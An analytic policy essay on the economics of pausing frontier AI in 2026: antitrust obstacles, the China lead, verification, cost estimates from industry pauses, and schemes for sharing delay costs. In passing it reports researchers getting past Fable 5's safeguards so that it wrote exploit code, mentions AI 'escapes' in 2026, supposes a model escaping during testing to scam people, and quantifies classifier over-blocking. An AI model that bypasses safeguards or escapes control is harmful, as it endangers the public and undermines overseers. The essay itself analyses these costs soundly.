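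Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so defendants cannot argue that it is too dangerous for a particular industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But companies would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss to find out, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

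He doesn't want a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance for collaboration between competitors, and he suggests that new guidelines explain when courts should weigh a safety pause on its merits. A statute would be simpler, because it would remove most of the antitrust problem and supply the penalty without companies having to promise each other anything.

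The antitrust problem doesn't excuse a company from pausing on its own. It also doesn't apply to a company that publishes a safety standard and follows it alone, without agreeing with its rivals that they will do the same.

### The argument about China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. He still wants to slow down. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

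On those figures, a six-week delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. The argument is therefore weak against short pauses but much stronger against the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. It also applies only to pauses that leave China out.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would push far beyond the current frontier after reaching it. Catching up with a model that somebody else has already built is easier than inventing the next one. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports export controls and three bills on the subject, so that American companies can afford reasonable precautions. thezvi would like him to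 say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, because that would show how much of his objection is really about China.

Pausing can also protect a lead. Anthropic is using its delay partly to improve security. If Chinese hackers could steal the finished weights, training the model sooner would shorten the American lead, and six weeks spent on security might be worth more than six weeks of progress. The case for racing is strongest for developers that can prevent their models from being stolen.

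### Checking a pause between countries

Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He has welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but neither could use it to verify that the other had stopped training a model.

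A pause agreed between two countries is hard to check from outside. Governments could count advanced chips and inspect the largest sites, but inspectors would also need to see what the chips were doing, and both countries would worry about losing commercial and military secrets. To stop progress, the agreement would have to cover research as well as training runs.

Imperfect inspections can deter violations if the penalty is large enough. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*, which must exceed 1 in the two-company game. The penalty must therefore be more than 2 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and more than 4 if it is 25 percent. At $1 billion per unit, the second penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. No court could impose that on a foreign government, so between countries the penalty would have to be something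 like tighter export controls or the end of the agreement.

Inspectors also have to be quick. If cheating goes unnoticed for *n* rounds of the repeated game, the cheater gets 4 in each of them, and pausing is at least as good as cheating only if *w*ⁿ is one-third or more. With a weight of 0.6, cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for more than two rounds. If a round lasts six weeks, as long as Anthropic delayed its next model, inspectors would have about three months to discover that the other side hadn't stopped.

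## What does delay cost, and who bears it?

By default, a developer that waits loses sales and part of its lead, its customers wait for a better model or lose one they already use, and the public gets AI's benefits later. The public also gets most of the gain in safety. There are few hard figures from the 2026 pauses, and nearly all come from the companies themselves. Simple estimates suggest that a six-week delay could cost a large developer over $1 billion, and that a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would make up for the public's losses. The size of the reduction needed depends mostly on how much good people expect AI to do, and the estimates of it below differ by a factor of about fifty.

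### Who loses and who gains

| Bearer | What delay takes away | What delay may bring |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that waits | Sales, part of its lead, and full use of the staff and computers it pays for | Fewer accidents, better security, a reputation for care |
| Its customers | A new model, a choice of suppliers, or particular functions | A safer product |
| Rivals that carry on | Very little | New customers and time to catch up |
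| The public | Earlier medical, scientific and economic benefits | A lower risk of catastrophe and more time to prepare |

Who loses from a delay, and how much, depends on when the developer stops. If it pauses training, it loses research time immediately, but customers notice nothing until the next model arrives late. Holding back a finished model costs the developer more, because it has already paid for the training and could be selling the model. Withdrawing a model from use is hardest on customers, who may have built products around it.

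Some of these losses are transfers. If a customer moves from OpenAI to Google for six weeks, OpenAI loses a sale and Google gains one, while the customer loses only the difference between the two products. Adding up one developer's lost sales therefore overstates the cost to society. A joint pause by all the leading developers is easier on them than a lone pause because they don't lose customers to each other, but it is harder on users, who can't find a better model elsewhere.

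### What the 2026 pauses cost the companies

The most specific figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference (running a trained model) it monitors. The percentage varies widely between types of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. At 20 percent, monitoring would add 1 percent to OpenAI's total computing if it covered 5 percent of that total, and 8 percent if it covered 40 percent.

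A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers. The company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now its investors are paying. Monitoring is more a cost of safeguards than of delay, since it continues after the pause ends.

OpenAI wrote in the same post that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, and on 18 August a significant number were still waiting. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, so other research waited longer. OpenAI would have needed much of this engineering even without a pause, so it is hard to say how much of the cost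 and delay the pause caused.

OpenAI also gave no figure for the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. It used the phrase while arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to emphasise the cost. The claim is still plausible, because the company lost 11 days of work on its strongest models. Any lost sales would come later, if the next product was late.

Moving staff from capability work to safety probably costs little in wages but gives up a lot of research. Suppose Anthropic moves 100 people from capability work to safety and security for six weeks, and each costs $1 million a year. Their pay for that time comes to about $12 million. The value of what they would have built is probably larger, but nobody can observe it. Anthropic had already made a similar choice before releasing its Fable 5 model in June. In the month before launch, it transferred enough staff from other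 teams to double the number working on the model's cyber safeguards.

The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its November delay is even weaker evidence, since other news may have moved the price, or investors may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident. Neither company has published how many customers it lost because of a pause. Even a jump in Google's sales during those weeks would prove little, because a new Google model could attract customers whether or not its rivals were pausing.

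Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. With so few cases, estimates of what a pause costs have to rely largely on arithmetic.

### A developer's loss in dollars

Take an invented company with revenue of $60 billion a year and a new model that would raise revenue by 20 percent, or $12 billion a year. A six-week delay defers

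$60 billion × 0.20 × 6/52 ≈ $1.4 billion

This figure is revenue, so the lost profit is smaller. If the company spends 40 cents on computing and support for every extra dollar of sales, it loses about $830 million in profit.

Whether the company recovers the $1.4 billion depends on what ends the model's useful life. If a rival's product will make the model obsolete on a fixed date, the company permanently loses six weeks of sales. If the model would sell for a year whenever it came out, the company receives the same $12 billion six weeks later, which costs it about $130 million at a 10 percent annual cost of capital. The more closely rivals follow, the closer the loss is to $1.4 billion.

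The company may also lose existing customers. If 2 percent leave and stay away for a year, that costs another $1.2 billion, almost as much as the deferred sales. Idle computers could add to the cost, although a company that pauses training can use many of them to serve customers or do safety research.

The lead lost to a delay is harder to value. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because the rival would have to repeat the leader's latest progress with weaker models.

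*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long countries can keep to a pause, also finds that a leader six months ahead can stop for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. This is weak confirmation because the model assumes a 12-month catch-up time.

A company probably cares more about the last month of its lead than the first. A four-week delay may lose it only some sales while it is well ahead, but could lose it first place once a rival is about to overtake it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, said in August that market pressure would partly determine how long OpenAI's effort lasted, according to The Next Web.

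### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The clearest example of a cost to users came from a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) also attributed the shutdown to this order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

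The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some of its own, and found they could identify the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, users lost access to the model for very little gain in safety, but the government's side is not public.

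Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The interruption lasted a little over 18 days, or 19 by some counts, so customers could use the model for about three of its first 22 days. Some US organisations had access to Mythos 5 again from 26 June.

Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage. The State of AI reports that running sessions failed and that new requests went to a weaker model. For many customers, the loss was therefore the difference between Fable 5 and that model, plus the trouble of switching. Suppose a firm has 200 programmers whose time costs $100 an hour, and each saves half an hour a day by using Fable 5 instead of the weaker model. Over the 12 weekdays without Fable 5, the firm loses $120,000.

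Compensation was limited. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions also warned that standard service agreements usually don't cover government-ordered suspensions. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, said businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had no recourse.

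The model also returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Price changes followed, though it is less clear that the suspension caused them. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and would then have to pay with credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* notes that this gave subscribers fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. Android Authority (2026) describes the move to credits as Anthropic's own decision and reports that the company extended the deadline to 12 July after a backlash.

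The case resembles a developer withdrawing a model after finding a danger, except that a developer could give notice. Businesses can protect themselves by arranging a second supplier, as a technology founder quoted by McCann recommends. Keeping a second supplier costs money every year, even when nobody withdraws a model, and it helps only if that supplier's model stays available.

### Losing a function instead of a model

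Restricted release spares most users a wait but withholds some capabilities from a few. The public version of GPT-6 Astra doesn't write exploits. This doesn't affect someone who uses it to draft letters, but a security tester outside OpenAI's trusted-access programme loses the function that would have been most useful. Testers who obey the rules also lose more than attackers who have another way to write exploits.

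Filters also burden people with harmless requests. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Axios quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

Small error rates can affect many people. Suppose users send a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are dangerous. A narrow margin stops 90 of the dangerous requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. A wider margin stops 99 and blocks 5 percent. The wider margin stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 4,400 for each additional dangerous request stopped. This may be a good trade if one dangerous request could help someone shut down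 a power grid, and if users whose harmless requests are blocked get an adequate answer from another model.

Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The company says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The retention affects customers' privacy even if no filter ever blocks them.

### When does the public come out ahead?

For the public, a delay pays when

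reduction in risk × loss from a catastrophe > benefits forgone

Suppose a year's delay costs 2 percent of one year's economic output, and people value avoiding a catastrophe at 50 years' output. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02/50, or 0.04 percentage points (one in 2,500). A six-week delay costs proportionately less, so it needs to cut the chance by only about 0.005 percentage points (one in 22,000).

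The hypothetical developer would need a much larger reduction in risk to justify the delay. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and considers only its own destruction in a catastrophe. To justify losing $1.4 billion, the six-week delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points, about thirty times what the public needs. A cut of 0.05 points would make the delay well worth it for the public but not for the shareholders, even if the company and the public agreed completely about the danger.

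However, the public's calculation is very sensitive to the assumed benefits. It counts the 2 percent loss only once. If AI would raise economic growth by 2 percentage points a year, starting a year late would leave output about 2 percent lower in every later year. Over 50 years, ignoring discounting and other growth, the loss would add up to a whole year's output. The delay would then have to cut the risk by 2 percentage points, fifty times as much as before.

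The formula also assumes that delay makes AI safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing.

Models already in use also remain dangerous during a pause. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model in the world, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how big the step is. A pause postpones the step without making it smaller, and the first risk keeps building in the meantime. Slowing down is therefore safer only if people learn enough in those months to make up for the added exposure.

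Delay can even increase the danger. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could shift work to less careful developers, let better algorithms pile up, or drive development into secret programmes. If a pause comes too early and appears pointless, people may also be less willing to support a later one when it would help more.

### Why economic models disagree

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that can use AI to grow richer at some risk of extinction. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes one version in which AI has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year. Each doubling of income is assumed to add the same amount to people's wellbeing ("log" preferences). Under that assumption, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years in return for growth of about 10 percent a year, which would raise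 consumption 50-fold.

The result follows from weighing another year's 10 percent growth in consumption against a 1 percent chance of losing everything. People should continue as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. As they become richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so eventually they should stop.

With log preferences, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises by one whenever consumption grows about 2.7-fold. It rises by about four over the 40 years, so it must start at about six to reach the limit of ten. If AI carried a 2 percent risk each year instead of 1 percent, the limit would be five. People would already be above it, so the best length of time to run AI would fall from 40 years to zero.

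Houlden (2024), extending Jones's work in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, argues that how much AI risk to accept depends mainly on how much growth AI brings, how dangerous it is, and how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who care less about becoming very rich should accept much less risk. But they should accept more if AI also prevents deaths from other causes, because AI then protects lives as well as threatening them. In the simple version of the model, waiting doesn't make AI safer, so the model is more useful for deciding when to stop using a dangerous technology than how long to pause while fixing it.

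Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that the main reason to wait is that society learns only over time how harmful a new technology will be. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and speed up over time. Quartz explains that this keeps options open, since a tool is easier to abandon before many industries depend on it.

Waiting can be worth more than adopting a technology immediately, even when immediate adoption is worthwhile. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year for five years but has a 10 percent chance of causing irreversible harm of 200. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 50 − (0.1 × 200), or 30. Waiting a year gives up 10, but if people learn by then whether the technology is harmful, they can adopt it only if it is safe. That is worth 0.9 × 40, or 36. If they learn nothing and adopt it anyway, waiting is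 worth only 40 − (0.1 × 200), or 20.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In Jones's model, higher growth instead makes a fixed risk easier to accept. The disagreement is partly about whether the danger of AI grows with its usefulness, which seems likely for models that can run cyberattacks or do scientific research.

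*Regulating Transformative Technologies* models firms that adopt a new technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm it causes. The published version says that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since some uses are riskier than others. According to Quartz, the economists who built the model suggest combining a tax with rules that limit the technology to low-risk sectors at first. This would preserve some of its benefits during the delay.

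### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, thinks the main cost of delay is human life. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below

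1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption about medicine.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe at the outset, *r* as the rate at which research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best waiting time is

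t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it produces these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
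| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The falls are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 20 percent down to 18 percent in a year. The longest waits come when the risk is high and research makes steady but not rapid progress. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. If research succeeds very quickly, a short wait is enough.

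At a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile in this model only while it cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, compared with 0.04 points in the first output calculation. The threshold is so much higher because each year of waiting deprives many people of the chance to live another 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to about 0.33 points.

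In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and much longer delays may be worthwhile, as he argued in 2003. Haggstrom calls the new paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom told a critic that he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes all things considered, but thought it worth working out its implications.

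Bostrom's conclusion about when to pause is more useful for designing gates. He expects safety research to progress fastest soon after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would have to keep the system secure during the pause, which is harder to take for granted after the attacks and escapes of 2026.

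In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is and learn from repeated tests. The best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. This supports capability-triggered gates over fixed-length delays, provided the people in charge respond to the results.

### Who among the public pays for the wait?

Delay harms some people much more than others, which averages hide. Bostrom points out that someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch at little personal risk. People who are poor or suffering also have less to lose and more to gain from an early success. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours a shorter wait. That follows only if AI's benefits reach them soon after launch. A new treatment that rich countries keep to themselves for a decade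 would do little for a sick person elsewhere.

Gan shows how a similar problem can arise for customers. In his model, a developer divides its computers between serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. Running at full speed has a 75 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. Alternatively, the developer can first put all its computers into safety research, then follow the same development path about a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, the developer then needs a smaller share of its computers to follow that path and can use the rest for more safety research. This plan lowers the risk to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

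Customers lose all the benefit in the first two years, and their five-year loss is small only because later services are so much more valuable. The average would be little comfort to a customer that needs the service now, such as a small business that may not last two years.

The figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The 8 percent figure assumes the lowest productivity at which this plan can meet both its safety limit and its deadline. If research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the developer can meet both by starting with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Better evidence about which safety research works would reduce both customers' losses and the danger.

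## How should the costs of delay be divided?

Few people have written directly about who should bear the costs of an AI pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest, asking whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power that extra safety work needs. Other ideas come from work on liability, regulation and joint pauses. That work mostly addresses other questions, so applying it to the cost of holding back a model requires some extrapolation.

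The developer should probably bear most of the cost of a delay, because it can do the most to keep the delay short. But making it bear the whole cost would give it a reason to avoid finding dangers, while full reimbursement would leave it little reason to prepare for them.

### One hold and four principles

Suppose a developer's test results trigger a deployment gate that delays a model by ten weeks, at a total cost of 100. Without an arrangement to share this cost, the developer bears 60, its users 30 and the rest of the public 10. These figures are invented and exclude sales that merely move to a rival.

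Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought leading labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on who should bear the costs of delay is harder, because four reasonable principles lead to different answers.

| Who should pay | In the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk | The developer | Rivals helped to create the race it was running |
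| Whoever benefits | Mostly the public, which gets most of the added safety | Many of those who benefit live abroad or are not yet born |
| Whoever can bear it | Large companies and taxpayers | They may have done nothing to cause the hold |
| Whoever can reduce it most cheaply | Usually the developer | The answer may become clear only after the hold |

Amodei applied the first principle to electricity in June 2026, when he argued that AI companies should absorb the power price increases their data centres cause. On jobs he comes closer to the third principle, suggesting taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to fund long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for workers. The same reasoning would put most of the 100 on the developer, though he wasn't writing about pauses in either case.

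The fourth principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to a pause, this means that who pays depends on why the hold lasted ten weeks. If the developer spent six weeks building filters it could have built earlier, then waited four weeks for a government laboratory to run a test, the developer would pay 60 and the government 40. Users can also reduce their own losses by keeping a second supplier.

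Some people would say the developer has lost nothing it was entitled to. In Marketplace's 2023 piece *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett agreed to some extent that pausing conflicts with a company's business model, but replied that a model with dangerous capabilities "is just not a good product". That is a good answer if the model really is dangerous, but it is less convincing for false alarms, which strict tests produce often.

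The party that pays first may also pass the cost on. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that rules on how people use AI fall first on users but also hurt developers by discouraging businesses from adopting the technology. Developers can also pass costs on to users by raising prices. The table shows how the 100 would be divided under seven arrangements.

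| Arrangement | Developer | Its rivals | Users | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Developer compensates everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer pays a fee of 10 for testing that halves the hold | 40 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Four developers split the developer's loss | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Developer recovers half its loss through higher prices | 30 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
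| Vetted users get the model during the hold | 52 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 80 |
| The state repays half of the developer's and users' losses | 30 | 0 | 15 | 55 | 100 |

### Making the developer pay

Developers already bear most of the cost of a voluntary pause. Amodei (2026) writes in his November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. The company's shares now trade publicly, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliges index funds to buy the shares. Part of the developer's 60 may therefore fall on ordinary savers who hold those funds.

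To make companies pay, Amodei mainly proposes fault-based liability, in which a careless company pays for harm in proportion to its fault. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. thezvi agrees, calling liability vital but insufficient on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

Liability covers harm, so it wouldn't shift any of the 100 in delay costs. It encourages pauses by making immediate release more expensive. Suppose that releasing the model immediately would cause expected harm of 300. If the developer expects courts to make it pay 10 percent of that, or 30, it will release the model rather than lose 60 by waiting. It will hold the model only if it expects to pay more than 20 percent.

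Full liability can also make a developer too cautious. If releasing a model would cause an expected harm of 80, all paid by the developer, and holding it back would cost the developer 60 and users and the public 40, the developer will hold it back even though release would cost less overall. It would make the right choice, to release, if it also had to bear the other 40, which it could do by giving users refunds or credit worth 30 and paying 10 into a public fund. This is the strongest argument for making the developer pay for everything, because a company that bears the full cost of both waiting and releasing has no reason to favour either.

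Victims may find it hard to prove fault, particularly if the developer holds all the records. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts extend negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care when a model causes economic or emotional injury by acting much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Courts would also adopt a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets a claimant rely on the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect. Courts could go further and treat it as evidence of carelessness if a developer releases a model when its own deployment gate says not to. That would give a company's policy some force in court, but also give the company a reason to write a vaguer one.

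Dean Ball objects to placing too much liability on AI developers. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, he compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, whose providers the United States has largely protected from liability for what their customers do. If nearly every industry relied on one company's models, he argues, liability for all that activity would be more risk than any firm could bear. He would still hold a developer responsible for its own conduct, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and started scamming people. On this view, liability suits gates on training and internal use better than gates on release, where the feared harm often comes from customers.

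Insurance could turn a rare, large loss into a regular payment. Businesses already insure against interruptions from causes such as fire, and a developer might insure against holds in the same way. If the developer bears the whole 100 and has a 10 percent chance of a hold each year, its expected annual loss is 10, and an insurer might charge 12. If it has safeguards ready that would cut the loss by three-quarters, the insurer could charge 4. The developer would then save 8 a year in premiums by preparing, even if no hold ever occurred.

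An insurer would have to know that a hold had happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining its next model or will see the work begin. An insured developer could call an ordinary engineering delay a safety pause and claim for it. The policy would therefore have to cover only holds that an independent test had triggered, which would exclude voluntary delays like Anthropic's.

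Developers could also pay for testing. Anthropic's June proposal would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, so the developer could instead pay an agency that chooses the evaluator. If a fee of 10 bought enough testing capacity to halve the hold, the developer's total loss, including the fee, would fall from 60 to 40, and users and the public would gain too. But extra testing capacity shortens a hold only if the tests are causing the delay, not if the developer has yet to build its safeguards.

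### Spreading the cost among developers

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the burden falls on the careful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argued during a 2023 debate about pauses that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so one without good enforcement hurts them the most. A rule that applied to all companies would spread the burden. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, when one company gets a dangerous result, the others must also pause related work.

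*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a gentler version, in which each developer must leave a minimum time between its frontier releases. Developers might start by delaying their next releases two weeks, then add two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. They would use the extra time for outside tests and reviews. A company that releases a frontier model every five weeks, or about ten a year, could release four a year with a 12-week minimum and two with a 24-week minimum.

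The main attraction of requiring a gap between public releases is that the rule is easy to check, because everyone can see when a model comes out. All the companies slow down together, and they can shorten the gaps again if an outsider refuses to join. But the same delay hurts some companies more than others. A start-up with one product and little cash may not survive a delay that would barely affect Google. The essay itself argues that Chinese developers, which are already some months behind, would give up less than American ones. The rule also doesn't stop a company from using its unreleased models to build better ones.

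Developers could instead share the cost of a delay while only the company with the dangerous model stops. If four developers split the 60 equally, each would pay 15. The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement under the Price–Anderson Act. If damages from an accident exceed a plant's private insurance, the operators of other reactors must contribute, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. A pool for AI holds could give developers the same incentive, but it could also make careful developers pay for careless ones unless contributions depended on each company's record.

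An American pool would also leave out foreign competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Kimi's developer would pay nothing into the pool and could gain customers while the American companies paid.

### Paying the company that pauses

A payment between rivals could change what the companies choose in the two-company game, where a company that carried on alone got 4 and the one that paused got 0. Suppose a law makes a company that carries on alone pay 1.5 to the one that pauses. The table gives the new payoffs, with the first company's listed first.

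| | Second company pauses | Second company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| First company carries on | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Pausing is now worth 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.5 rather than 1 if it doesn't. With a payment of *P*, the company that carries on alone gets 4 − *P* and the one that pauses alone gets *P*. Pausing is better in both cases if

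3 > 4 − *P* and *P* > 1

which both mean that the payment must be above 1. A fine of the same size would also make pausing the better choice, but a company that paused alone would still get nothing. The payment protects it if its rival carries on anyway. If both companies respond as the table predicts, they both pause and neither pays.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, or therefore how large the payment should be. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses illustrative figures for two countries, in which each gets 2.5 if both hold back, and a country that races alone gets 3.2. A payment would then have to exceed the difference, 0.7. But according to the paper, no evidence guides two of the values behind these payoffs. If a lead in AI is worth far more than in this example, the payment might have to be larger than any company could afford.

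The payment could also reward the wrong company. In the game, both companies' work is equally worth stopping, but in practice a developer might have to pause because its model was dangerous while its rival continued with a safe one. The rival should then owe nothing. A fair rule would require payment only from a company that continued with a model that had passed the same threshold and lacked adequate safeguards. An independent body would have to test both models and confirm that the company receiving the payment had stopped.

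Companies would be unwise to arrange such payments among themselves, because paying a competitor to stay out of the market is a well-known antitrust offence. American courts have heard cases about drug companies that paid rivals to delay cheaper versions of their medicines. AI developers face legal trouble even without payments. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI development. Lawyers now advise AI labs on such risks, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026). A payment set by law would largely avoid the antitrust risk.

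### What users might pay

The four consumers also complained that a slowdown would delay improvements to their paid AI subscriptions. Whether users should accept some of that loss depends partly on what they get in return. They benefit from safer products, and some of them create the demand that developers are racing to meet, but most have no influence over how a developer trains its models.

A developer can pass on its costs by raising prices. If it recovers 30 of its 60 this way, the cost to users rises from 30 to 60. A company that pauses alone will find this difficult, because customers can leave for a rival that hasn't raised its prices. Raising prices is easier when every developer has to pause, so a common rule may leave users paying more of the cost.

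Vetted access reduces the total cost by letting some people use the model during the hold. If access for approved hospitals and security teams saves users 12 and earns the developer 8, the cost of the hold falls from 100 to 80, not counting any harm the approved users might cause. The people still locked out bear most of the users' remaining loss, and a small clinic may find it harder to pass the vetting than a large hospital.

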